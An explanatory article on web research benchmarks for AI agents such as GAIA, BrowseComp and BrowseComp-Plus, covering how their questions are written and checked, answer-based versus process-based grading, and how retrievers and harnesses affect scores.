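# Web research benchmarks for AI agents: grading the answer, grading the search, and choosing how the agent reaches the web

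## What web research benchmarks are and how the agents they test work

A web research benchmark is a set of questions for measuring how well an AI system finds information on the web. Each question takes several searches to answer, sometimes dozens, but has one short correct answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Testers run the system on every question, compare its answers with the reference answers and report the percentage it got right. Two of the most widely used benchmarks are GAIA, which a team from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released in November 2023, and BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

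Web research benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result, and chooses again until it gives a final answer. Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent can look up information it didn't learn in training.

### The agent's loop

Research agents generally follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). In each turn, the model first writes out its reasoning, in ordinary language, about what it has found and what it still lacks. It then takes an action, such as a web search, and receives an observation, such as a list of search results, which it can use in the next turn.

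Yao and colleagues gave their model three actions, all on Wikipedia. It could fetch the first five sentences of an article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or end the task with an answer. They kept these tools weak on purpose, so that the model had to reason its way to the right article. Current agents have much better search engines but hardly more kinds of action. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimal set as a search tool that returns ranked titles, addresses and short extracts (snippets); a fetch tool that returns the content of one page; and a command to stop.

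The model only produces text. The harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompt, limits and memory, runs the searches and feeds the results back. Deciding what the model should remember is difficult. In Nakano, Hilton and colleagues' *WebGPT* (2021), an early OpenAI system that answered questions through a text-only browser, the model began every step afresh from a written summary of its current state and lost anything the summary left out. A harness can instead keep everything. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents in a harness that added each turn to a running history. One, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its attempts without an answer, mostly because the history had outgrown the amount of text its model could take in.

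Agents can reach the web in three ways. With text access, the agent uses a search tool and a page reader that return text, as in the loops just described. With API access, it calls the interface that a website offers to other programs and receives data without displaying a page. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach. With graphical browsing, the agent views screenshots of a browser and clicks and types as a person would.

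### One question from first search to answer

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on several facts that the agent must find in turn, usually on different pages. Here is an invented example: "The first album by a folk group called the Marrow Sisters has a lighthouse on its cover. A storm destroyed that lighthouse, and the coastal authority rebuilt it. Where was the engineer who designed the new tower born?"

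The agent doesn't know the name of the engineer or the lighthouse, so it decides to start with the album cover and searches for the group's name plus "first album cover lighthouse". Among the five results is a record dealer's listing, whose snippet identifies the lighthouse on the cover as Skellan Point. The agent then searches for "Skellan Point lighthouse storm rebuilt" and gets a local history society's page. The snippet covers the storm but breaks off before the rebuilding, so the agent opens the page and finds the designer's name, Tobias Arkle, halfway down. Its third search, for Arkle's birthplace, returns two men with that name, one of them a cricketer. The agent opens the other man's obituary, which lists Skellan Point among his works, confirming that he is the right Arkle. The obituary gives his birthplace as Hartsmere, so the agent answers "Hartsmere" and stops.

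That took three searches and two opened pages. Real attempts run longer. Liu and colleagues tested their six agents on *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. Depending on the agent, the median number of searches per question was between 14 and 33, while the median number of documents opened was only one to three. However, the search snippets there could be a few hundred words long, so an agent could do much of its reading without opening a document.

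### Marking the answer or marking the work

The full record of one attempt is its trajectory: the question, the reasoning, the searches, the pages read and the final answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write it as a sequence,

H = { q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τ_T, a_T) }

where q is the question and each τ, a and o is one turn's reasoning, action and observation. The last action, a_T, is the answer. It has no observation after it because the attempt is over.

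Answer-based evaluation checks only whether a_T matches the reference answer. Process-based evaluation looks at the trajectory, such as the evidence the agent found, the sources it cited and the steps it wasted. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write whole research reports, defines its process score as a judgement of how the system conducts the research, not only of the text it produces.

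Most web research benchmarks grade the answer rather than the search, mainly for practical reasons. Testers can grade hundreds of short answers quickly and automatically. To grade the search, they must first decide what counts as good evidence for each question. For BrowseComp-Plus, this meant using automated search to find supporting documents and then having people verify them.

People were checking evidence before agents of this kind existed. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) had its question writers mark the exact sentences that led to each answer, so that testers could compare a system's evidence with theirs. WebGPT could quote passages as it browsed, and human judges used those quotations to check its answers.

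### Two routes to the same right answer

A different agent might answer the Marrow Sisters question by guessing. Its model learned in training that Tobias Arkle came from Hartsmere and built many of the lighthouses on that coast. Without looking for the album, the agent infers that the engineer was probably Arkle, searches for "Tobias Arkle born Hartsmere", finds a snippet confirming the birthplace, and answers "Hartsmere".

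Answer-based evaluation gives the guessing agent the same score as the agent that traced the lighthouse from the album cover. But the guessing agent checked only where Arkle came from. It assumed that he had designed this tower, which was the part of the question that needed research. If a rival of Arkle's had designed it, the same steps would have produced a wrong answer that a real web page appeared to support.

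*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses the trajectory to tell these routes apart, by tracing where the key information in each search query first appeared. The agent that traced the lighthouse took the name "Arkle" from the history society's page, so its third search is a retrieval-originated query. The guessing agent took the name from its own reasoning, so its search is a model-originated query. When *LiveBrowseComp* applied this test to agents working on BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the queries were model-originated for every model, and the share grew as the attempts went on. Guessing and then checking is therefore ordinary behaviour for these agents, although this doesn't mean that half of the answers were guesses, since an agent can try a hunch, drop it and then find the answer properly.

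Benchmarks disagree about whether this guessing is bad behaviour. Human researchers often work from hunches too. *Demystifying deep search* (2025), which also introduced a benchmark, gives extra credit to an agent that searches, fills in the remaining steps from memory and gets the right answer in no more steps than the reference route. *LiveBrowseComp* treats heavy reliance on memory as a failure, on the grounds that the agent's search loses direction when the fact it needs is outside what the model has learned. I think the difference comes down to purpose. Someone who only wants correct answers about settled facts has little reason to mind the guessing, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the agent will handle last month's events.

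Much of this disagreement comes from people having different purposes. An agent's guessing matters little to someone who only wants correct answers about settled facts, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the agent will handle last month's events.

An agent can reach a right answer through mistakes as well as lucky guesses. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct attempts at HotpotQA questions by their searching model and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% of 50 correct attempts by the same model reasoning without search. These are small samples from a 2022 model, so the percentages won't carry over to current agents, but the problem isn't new. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "high-score illusion" for what happens when testers count such attempts as full successes.

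### From single lookups to web research

GAIA and BrowseComp descend from older question-answering datasets, which required far less searching. Natural Questions, from 2019, is typical. *ReQA* (2019) describes it as a set of over 320,000 real Google queries, each paired with a Wikipedia article that had appeared in the top five results. Because the article was supplied, a system only had to find the answer in it, if it was there.

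HotpotQA, a year older, has questions that take two steps to answer. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and had them write questions that needed both. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the group's album *Apple* was due out. The reader has to learn from one paragraph that this was Andrew Wood and from the other that he had sung in Malfunkshun. *Demystifying deep search* points out that the wording still reveals the steps: find the member, then find his old band. BrowseComp questions instead describe their target through several attributes and leave the agent to work out where to start.

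Simple fact questions became a much weaker test once models could search the web. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer, collected adversarially against GPT-4's responses. The benchmark was meant to test whether models "know what they know", and its questions were hard for a model working from memory, but a model with a search engine could answer many of them with a single search. By the following spring, according to InfoQ's report *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, OpenAI was describing SimpleQA as "saturated" by models with fast browsing tools. It offered BrowseComp as a harder replacement, with 1,266 questions whose answers might take tens or even hundreds of websites to find.

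GAIA had moved toward longer tasks more than a year earlier. It tests general assistants more broadly than BrowseComp does. Of its 466 questions, 355 call for web browsing, and some involve spreadsheets, images or code. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places both benchmarks at the end of this progression from single lookups to open-ended searching.

### What a high score might mean

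Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues introduced the GAIA benchmark in *GAIA* (2024) and argued for marking only the answer. They compared their questions to proof of work, a kind of computing problem that is laborious to solve and trivial to check. If an agent can get the answer only by completing the steps, a correct answer is evidence that it completed them, and nobody needs to inspect the trajectory. They chose answers that should not appear in plain text in a model's training data, but acknowledged that a model might have memorised some of the evidence for a question instead of finding it on the web.

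That argument depends on the word "only", but the guessing agent got to Hartsmere without the steps. The harness also affects the score, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the model alone. *Bathys* (2026), a report on a search agent, warns that changing the search tools, the prompt or the stopping rule can shift scores by a large margin even when the model stays the same, and treats its own numbers as measurements of model and harness together.

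An agent may score well on a web research benchmark because it searches well, because its model remembers a great deal, because its harness came with an excellent search engine, or because somebody posted the test's answers online and the agent found them. You can't tell which from the percentage alone. OpenAI made only a modest claim for BrowseComp, comparing it to programming competitions, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding ability.

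## Writing questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

How much a score can mean depends first on how the questions were written. Questions that take a lot of work to answer but little to grade are hard to write, because the research that takes people the most effort in ordinary life, such as deciding whether to move to another city, rarely ends in an answer that can be marked right or wrong. GAIA gets around this by chaining simple tasks that lead to one short answer, while BrowseComp starts with a short answer and builds a question that makes that answer hard to find.

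### GAIA: easy steps, and plenty of them

Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that people would find tedious but not difficult. They wrote a first batch themselves and gave it to paid annotators as examples, along with some rules. The answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time, and not appear online in plain text. The question had to rely on a source that would probably stay online, such as a Wikipedia article. Annotators later also had to check that the website holding the evidence did not bar automated visitors.

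One of the easier questions asks how many patients the US National Institutes of Health website lists as actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in people with acne, which ran from January to May 2018. The annotator found the site through Google, searched it for "h pylori acne", opened the matching clinical trial, checked its dates and found the number, 90, in the tabular view. This took eight minutes and required only a web browser.

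A harder question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. Who in the smaller astronaut's NASA Astronaut Group (his recruitment class) had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, and how many minutes was it? Anyone who never flew is excluded. The smaller astronaut is Pete Conrad, reflected in Alan Bean's visor on the Moon. Conrad belonged to the second group, nine men whom NASA recruited in 1962, so the solver has to look up the flights of all nine. The exclusion is there because one of them, Elliot See, died before he could fly. Of the other eight, Ed White spent the least time in space. He flew once, for 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, or 5,876 minutes, so the reference answer is "White; 5876".

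Nothing in that chain is difficult, but one slip anywhere spoils the answer. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels, mostly by how many steps and tools the annotators had used:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Typical route | up to 5 steps, at most one tool | roughly 5 to 10 steps, several tools | any number of steps and tools |
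| Human score | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Average human time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |

The boundaries are loose. The acne question sits in Level 1 although its annotator listed eight steps, and the NASA question is Level 3.

According to the annotators, web browsing is the most common requirement, but 154 questions need code or a calculator, 138 need the solver to understand a medium other than text, such as an image or a recording, and 129 need the solver to open particular kinds of file. Many questions have more than one of these requirements. Browsing here means finding and reading information, with no actions on a website beyond clicks, so an agent never has to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left those actions out because they saw no easy way to test them on real websites without spamming the owners.

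Most of the work went into making sure each question had only one answer. Two new annotators independently answered each of 623 drafts, and both gave the writer's answer on only 55%. Including drafts where one checker had made a mistake, 68% were sound as written, but only 47% of Level 3 drafts were. The team repaired or dropped the rest. Some faults are hard for a writer to notice, such as not saying which version of a web page to use when the versions differ. Writing, checking and repairing took about two hours of annotator time per question.

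The overall human score of 92% comes from the same exercise and is slightly inflated because it covers only the questions that passed. A question could pass only if at least one of its two checkers gave the same answer as the writer, so drafts that defeated both checkers were left out of the score. People still did far better than machines in 2023, when GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins answered 30% of Level 1 questions and none in Level 3.

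### BrowseComp: starting from the answer

For BrowseComp, OpenAI's human trainers started with a fact and then wrote a question that made the fact "hard to find but easy to verify", according to InfoQ.

Suppose the answer is the title of an invented novel, *The Winter Timetable* by Maud Ferrier. The writer learns from the publisher's page that the novel came out in 1974 and takes place during a ferry strike, from an obituary that Ferrier had worked as a vet, and from a football club's history page that her brother was a goalkeeper. The writer could now ask, "Which 1974 novel about a ferry strike was written by a former vet whose brother kept goal for a football club?" But a search engine might find the answer from the query "1974 novel ferry strike". So the writer replaces the details that work as search terms with vaguer ones: "A 1970s novel takes place during a strike. Its author once worked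 with animals and had a sibling known in sport. What is the novel's title?"

Suppose 400 novels from that decade involve a strike, and checking each one means opening three pages. An agent starting from the question may have to open up to 1,200 pages, while a grader who already has the title opens three. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which novel to check, so grading stays easy however hard the question gets.

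The trainers also had to show that their questions were hard. For each question, they confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's o1 and an early version of its Deep Research agent all failed to answer it, and that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They also judged that most people would need more than ten minutes to find the answer.

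Keeping only the questions that certain models fail lowers those models' scores. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, includes a synthetic set of 100 questions built partly by filtering for model failure, and reports it as a stress test, separately from its main score. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 26% on that set. On BrowseComp, the effect seems to fade quickly as models change. The finished Deep Research solved around half of the questions, although an early version of it was one of the models used to screen them.

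OpenAI then had people try 1,255 of the questions without AI help. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, they answered 29.2% within two hours, and 86.4% of those answers matched the reference. That is about 317 matching answers, or a quarter of the questions they tried. *LiveBrowseComp* later recruited new annotators, who did about as well, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

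GAIA and BrowseComp are therefore hard in different senses. An agent that scores 60% on GAIA does worse than an ordinary person given 15 minutes, while the same score on BrowseComp would be more than twice what people achieved in two hours.

### The answer fits, but is it the only one?

People in OpenAI's trial gave answers that differed from the reference in roughly 50 cases. Some had surely made mistakes, but others may have found an answer that fit every clue just as well. The match rate alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

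Working backwards makes this hard to rule out. The writer of the Ferrier question knows that *The Winter Timetable* fits all the clues. To know that no other novel fits, the writer would have to go through every strike novel of the 1970s, which is exactly the search that the question is meant to make impractical. All the writer can do is make a rival unlikely. If the clues are independent of one another, the expected number of rivals is roughly

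N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where N is the number of novels from the decade and each p is the share of them that fits one clue. Take 20,000 novels and suppose that the precise clues (a transport strike, a vet, a professional footballer) fit one in 500, one in 500 and one in 200. The expected number of rivals is 0.0004, and the writer can relax. The vaguer clues in the final version might fit one in 50, one in 50 and one in 20. Now the expected number is 0.4, which means about a one-in-three chance that at least one other novel fits. The figures are invented, but the trade-off is real: the vagueness that defeats the search engine also lets rivals in.

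Real BrowseComp questions can be about as loose. *BrowseComp-Plus* breaks one down into its clues. The question asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication must have three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. Three web pages are enough to confirm the reference answer, but the PhD clue must fit a huge number of academic authors.

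*BrowseComp-Plus* also removed 13 questions after evidence collection showed that the answer was ambiguous or that several answers were valid. One question asked for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the forum credited three people. Another depended on a book's author later returning to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name. Thirteen is probably an undercount, since the annotators were looking for pages that supported the given answer and had no reason to look for other valid answers.

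*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark built the same way, did look for them. Ten experts wrote its questions directly in Chinese, because translated English questions tended to turn into keyword matches or depend on websites with no Chinese equivalent. The writers tried three sets of keywords on each of three search engines and revised any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. They also revised questions that two chatbots with web search could consistently answer with little effort. This left 480 drafts, which went through two stages of checking.

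The first stage removed easy questions. Each annotator tried other people's questions for ten minutes, using only search engines, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the 76 that somebody solved in that time. In the second stage, they gave the remaining 404 questions to several of the strongest AI systems, including OpenAI's research agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had them write out their reasoning and answers. People then checked whether any answer that differed from the reference still met all the question's conditions, and dropped the question if one did. This removed 115 questions, leaving 289.

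More than a quarter of the questions turned out to have more than one answer, even though experts had written them to have only one and they had already passed one round of checking. There is no comparable figure for BrowseComp. Its writers may have been luckier or more careful, but they used such a similar method that some of their questions probably have more than one answer too. Using agents to check for other answers works because a capable agent's wrong answers are the most plausible alternatives anyone is likely to find, but it catches only the alternatives that some system happens to propose. Zhou and colleagues say that uniqueness "cannot be fully guaranteed", partly because the web keeps changing. They also ran no long human trial, so the only human baseline for the 289 questions is that colleagues failed to answer them in ten minutes.

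Newer benchmarks automate more of this work, although Mialon and colleagues had argued that people were essential for writing varied, well-grounded questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three cooperating agents to write 800 questions about recent events. One agent gathers facts and drafts the question, another throws out facts that look unreliable or too well known, and a third turns the draft into a graph. Each link in the graph follows a relation, such as from a novel to its author, combines two conditions, or excludes something. Software then looks for unnecessary clues and for ways to reach the answer that skip the intended steps.

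To check for other valid answers, six models attempt each question three times. The question is dropped if at least 15 of the 18 attempts (more than 80%) give the same wrong answer. This filter is much weaker than the one in *BrowseComp-ZH*. It would keep a question even if half the attempts found the same valid alternative. People checked 400 of the finished questions against the evidence the agents had collected, and 87.8% passed every test. They did not search for other answers, so this figure is only weak evidence that the answers are unique. In a separate trial with a two-hour limit, people solved 22% of the questions.

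### Asking for every answer

Some benchmarks require a complete list of answers instead of a single one. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 prompts, many of this kind. One asks for every country with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023.

Such a question can have several valid answers without being flawed, but its writer has to know them all. Naming the dataset makes this manageable. For each question, three reviewers also researched the answer without seeing the writer's list, and the team then settled any differences or dropped the question.

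For the agent, the new difficulty is knowing when to stop. With a single answer, it can stop once a candidate fits all the clues. With a list, nothing marks the end, and an agent that has found seven countries can't easily tell whether an eighth doesn't exist or has merely escaped it. Gupta and colleagues therefore score both kinds of error. If S is the set of items the agent submits and G is the correct set, then

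precision P = |S ∩ G| / |S|, recall R = |S ∩ G| / |G|, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the full list has eight countries and an agent lists ten, seven of them correct, its precision is 0.7, its recall is 0.875 and its F1 is about 0.78. Adding guesses raises recall but lowers precision. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the highest average F1 in the first results, at 82%, but returned exactly the right set for only 66% of prompts. Some of the gap came from stopping early, and some from adding items that did not belong.

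Each of the 200 tasks in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the columns of a table, and the agent has to find the rows and fill in every cell. One asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, which comes to 533 rows. None of these facts is hard to find, but in the paper's words, "the sheer volume is overwhelming". Wong and colleagues dropped any task that a model could complete from memory, and any that a person finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. On a sample of 100 tasks, people needed an average of 2.33 hours and 44 pages per task.

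A task counts as a success only if the entire table is right, which is very hard at this size. An agent that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 1,000-cell table without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The best system in 2025 succeeded on 5.1% of tasks. People working alone, with any tools they liked and no time limit, succeeded on 20%, though that figure comes from only 20 tasks. Partial credit is more informative, and by that measure the same people scored an F1 of 82.4% on single cells and 69.2% on complete rows. By July 2026, *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, had reached 76.9% and 59.7% respectively.

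*DeepWideSearch* (2025) combines a BrowseComp-style search with this kind of collecting. In its 220 tasks, identifying the items that belong in the table takes about four search steps, compared with just over one in *WideSearch*. The agent must then collect about 414 pieces of information per task on average.

### Requests that neither recipe covers

A request to compare the treatments for a disease calls for a report of several pages, and there is no reference answer to grade it against. Other benchmarks test this kind of work. DeepResearch Bench, which *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) uses as its starting point, sets 100 PhD-level report-writing tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, its graders score coverage, depth, readability and how well the report follows instructions, and check the citations separately. GAIA and BrowseComp leave out such open-ended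 tasks so that grading hardly depends on the grader's judgment.

People also ask vague questions, but the recipes remove the vagueness before any agent sees it. Mialon and colleagues admit that some GAIA questions read unnaturally because of the detail that keeps the answer unique. A real user, they write, would ask an under-specified question, and a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep the most trustworthy one. They left this out because it is difficult to grade. Wong and colleagues started from real users' queries, found them often ambiguous, and had annotators rewrite them. None of these tests penalizes an agent for never asking the user what they meant.

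Question writers also mostly avoid conflicting sources. BrowseComp's trainers chose facts with indisputable answers. Where sources might disagree, questions in GAIA and *DeepSearchQA* often name the one to use. For example, a GAIA question about the butterfat in a pint of ice cream specifies the US federal standards as Wikipedia reported them in 2020. This is fair to the agent, but it spares the agent a decision that a researcher would normally have to make. Wang and colleagues, who survey benchmarks in *EvoBrowseComp*, single out SealQA, from 2025, for testing how agents cope with noisy and conflicting search results.

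## Searching the live web or a fixed collection of pages

Testers can let agents search the live web, or they can save a large collection of pages and have every agent search that. OpenAI wrote BrowseComp for the live web, which agents usually reach through a commercial search service. The choice of what to search affects the score because a model can't use a page that its search tool never returns.

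### What a live score mixes together

Suppose one laboratory tests its agent in March with one company's search service and gets 52%, and another tests a different agent in June with a different service and gets 58%. The second agent may be better, but its search service may also be better at finding obscure pages, or a page published in April may answer a few of the questions. The June test may also have been harder, if a website that held evidence in March had closed by then. Nobody can separate these explanations afterwards, because search companies don't publish how they rank pages and nobody kept a copy of the web as it stood in March.

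*BrowseComp-Plus* made this case against live testing in 2025. It also objected to the high cost of running commercial search services at this scale. People who build retrievers, the components that take a query and return ranked documents, can't use BrowseComp to compare their work, because a commercial service doesn't let anyone swap its retriever for another.

The main argument for live testing is that people use these agents on the live web, which has broken pages, interactive pages and recent news. A saved collection has little of this and becomes more outdated over time.

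### How BrowseComp-Plus replaced the web

OpenAI released BrowseComp's questions and answers without the pages that support them, so *BrowseComp-Plus* gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages supporting each clue. Finding support for a known answer is much easier than finding the answer, but o3 still returned nothing usable for 124 of the 1,266 questions, which left 1,142.

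Next, the team downloaded the pages that o3 had cited. For 137 questions, at least one page failed to download, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. The team dropped those questions, since one missing page could leave a clue with no support, and kept the other 1,005.

Fourteen university students then checked the pages by hand. They marked the passage that supported each clue, then decided whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If not, they looked for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours, and 830 questions passed. The team also removed 42 BrowseComp questions that depended on distances in Google Maps, because a saved map page can't replace the map service.

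The students labelled an evidence document as gold if it contains the final answer. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is 7, a homepage listing seven papers is a gold document even if the number 7 doesn't appear on it. On average, each question has 6.1 evidence documents and 2.9 gold documents.

A collection made up only of evidence would be too easy to search, so the team added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to a Google search service, and saved up to 100 results for each. For the Marrow Sisters question, such queries might be "lighthouses rebuilt after a storm" and "folk album with lighthouse on cover", which would return many pages about other lighthouses. After they removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words each.

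Testers can also compare an agent's citations with the labels, and *LiveBrowseComp* removed the labelled pages to see what agents would answer without them.

### Changing only the retriever

With the collection fixed, the team could change only the retriever, and they compared several, including BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, ranks a document higher the more often the query's words appear in it, and gives more weight to rare words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's. It can match a query about a vet to a page about an animal doctor, which BM25 would miss.

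Each search returned the top five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The results for six of the models were as follows:

| Model | Correct with no search | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question, BM25 | Searches per question, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
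| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Replacing BM25 with the stronger retriever added 14 points to GPT-5's score while slightly reducing the number of searches it needed. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 more than doubled. The choice of retriever can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Sonnet 4 by almost five points with BM25 but lost to it by eight with the stronger retriever.

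The model still matters a lot. With the same retriever, GPT-5 got twice as many questions right as GPT-4.1, partly because it searched for longer. o3 with the weak retriever also beat GPT-4.1 with the strong one.

The rest of the harness also affects the score. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when the team let the model open whole documents instead of only their first 512 tokens, and to 47.1% when a second model re-sorted the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 saw them.

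Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, ran GPT-5.4 on all 830 questions in three harnesses that searched the same index, the prepared data that a retriever searches. It scored 84.7% in the first harness, 91.5% in the second and 94.9% in CORE, their own. The first harness returned about 26,000 tokens per search, while CORE returned about 3,400 by selecting the most relevant snippet of each passage. CORE also left out snippets that the agent had already seen. Unlike the other two harnesses, CORE re-ranks its results with a second model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how results are presented.

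### Handing over the evidence

*BrowseComp-Plus* also tested GPT-4.1 without search, giving it all the labelled evidence for each question. It got 93.5% right, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Human reviewers confirmed that the evidence contained the answers to the questions the model missed, so those errors were failures of reasoning.

So most of the difficulty in these questions lies in finding the right pages. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering, yet it could put the facts together almost every time once it had them. That is to be expected when questions are written by starting from the answer and working backwards.

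An agent needs more than a perfect retriever, because finding the pages also takes reasoning. With the full text of each question as a single search query, the top five results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B contained 14.5% of the evidence documents, and those from BM25 contained 1.2%. GPT-5, writing its own queries for Qwen3-Embedding-8B over about 22 searches, retrieved 79% of the evidence documents. It decided what to look for next based on what it had just read.

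The test also gave GPT-4.1 the evidence without irrelevant pages mixed in. In a real attempt, the agent may run a dozen searches before the relevant page turns up, and it has to recognise that page among many irrelevant ones.

### Searching without an index

An agent can also do without a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, stored the BrowseComp-Plus collection as ordinary files and let the agent explore it with terminal commands. The most important command is grep, which prints every line containing a given piece of text. To find the lighthouse engineer, such an agent could list every file that mentions "Skellan Point", keep those that also contain "rebuilt", and read only the few lines around each match. A conventional retriever would return five documents ranked by overall similarity, and the right one might not be among them.

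Replacing the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever with terminal commands raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 69.0% to 80.0% and lowered the cost of the full run from $1,440 to $1,016. The gain was larger for GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, which scored 45% with the retriever and 73% with terminal commands on a sample of 100 questions. It kept most of that gain, scoring 61%, when Li and colleagues allowed only grep and a command for reading files.

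On that sample, the terminal agent did better despite finding 28% of the gold documents, about half as many as the agent with the retriever. It got more out of the ones it found because it could go straight to the relevant lines and search again for a name it had just read. Li and colleagues also looked at 176 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly with terminal commands and missed with the retriever. In 142 of them, the agent with the retriever had retrieved at least one gold document, and in 59 it had retrieved all of them. This qualifies the 93.5% result, since an agent can retrieve the right pages during a long search and still not answer correctly.

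Searching with grep gets worse quickly as the collection grows, because grep has to read every file. The original 100,195 documents contain about 3.2 billion characters. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection by adding unrelated web pages, commands per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 attempts reached the command limit. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains small models to search this way, notes that the approach can take up to an hour per query with a large model.

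Others have tried to fix this by bringing back a retriever. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), BM25 picks out a limited set of documents, and the agent uses terminal commands to explore only those. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), software ranks the documents and the search goes through them in that order, so promising ones come up early.

This method's 80% score is encouraging for someone with a large private archive, but it depends on running grep over a locally stored collection much smaller than the web. Nobody can run grep over the whole web, and live search services offer no equivalent.

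### Is a hundred thousand pages enough?

BrowseComp-Plus may be easier than searching the live web. It keeps the 830 BrowseComp questions for which o3 or a student, already given the answer, could find text pages supporting every clue. The third of BrowseComp that the team dropped may well include the questions with the most obscure evidence. The team acknowledge that using o3 for the first pass may also have favoured pages that o3 tends to find. The distractors are realistic but few, since up to 5% of the collection is evidence for one of the questions, a far larger share than on the web.

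GPT-5 scored 59.9% with a Google search service, between its scores on the fixed collection with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This suggests that the collection can be harder or easier than the live web, depending on the retriever.

The team tested the effect of size by adding educational web pages until the collection held 9.77 million documents. The share of evidence in Qwen3-Embedding-8B's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's share rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. Search-R1, an open model trained to use search, went from 10.4% to 8.3% correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 3.9% to 4.7% with BM25. Qwen3-Embedding-8B stayed ahead, and the team concluded that the smaller collection was good enough for comparing systems. That seems fair for comparing retrievers, but the test is weaker evidence about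 strong agents, since Search-R1 makes fewer than two searches per question.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more demanding approach, identifying which existing benchmark questions can be answered from ClimbMix, a collection that NVIDIA put together for training language models. ClimbMix has 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus, and nobody chose them with these questions in mind. AI agents broke each question into separate facts and searched ClimbMix for a document supporting each one. Other agents then looked for rival answers, and one of the researchers reviewed the result. The researchers added no documents to fill gaps.

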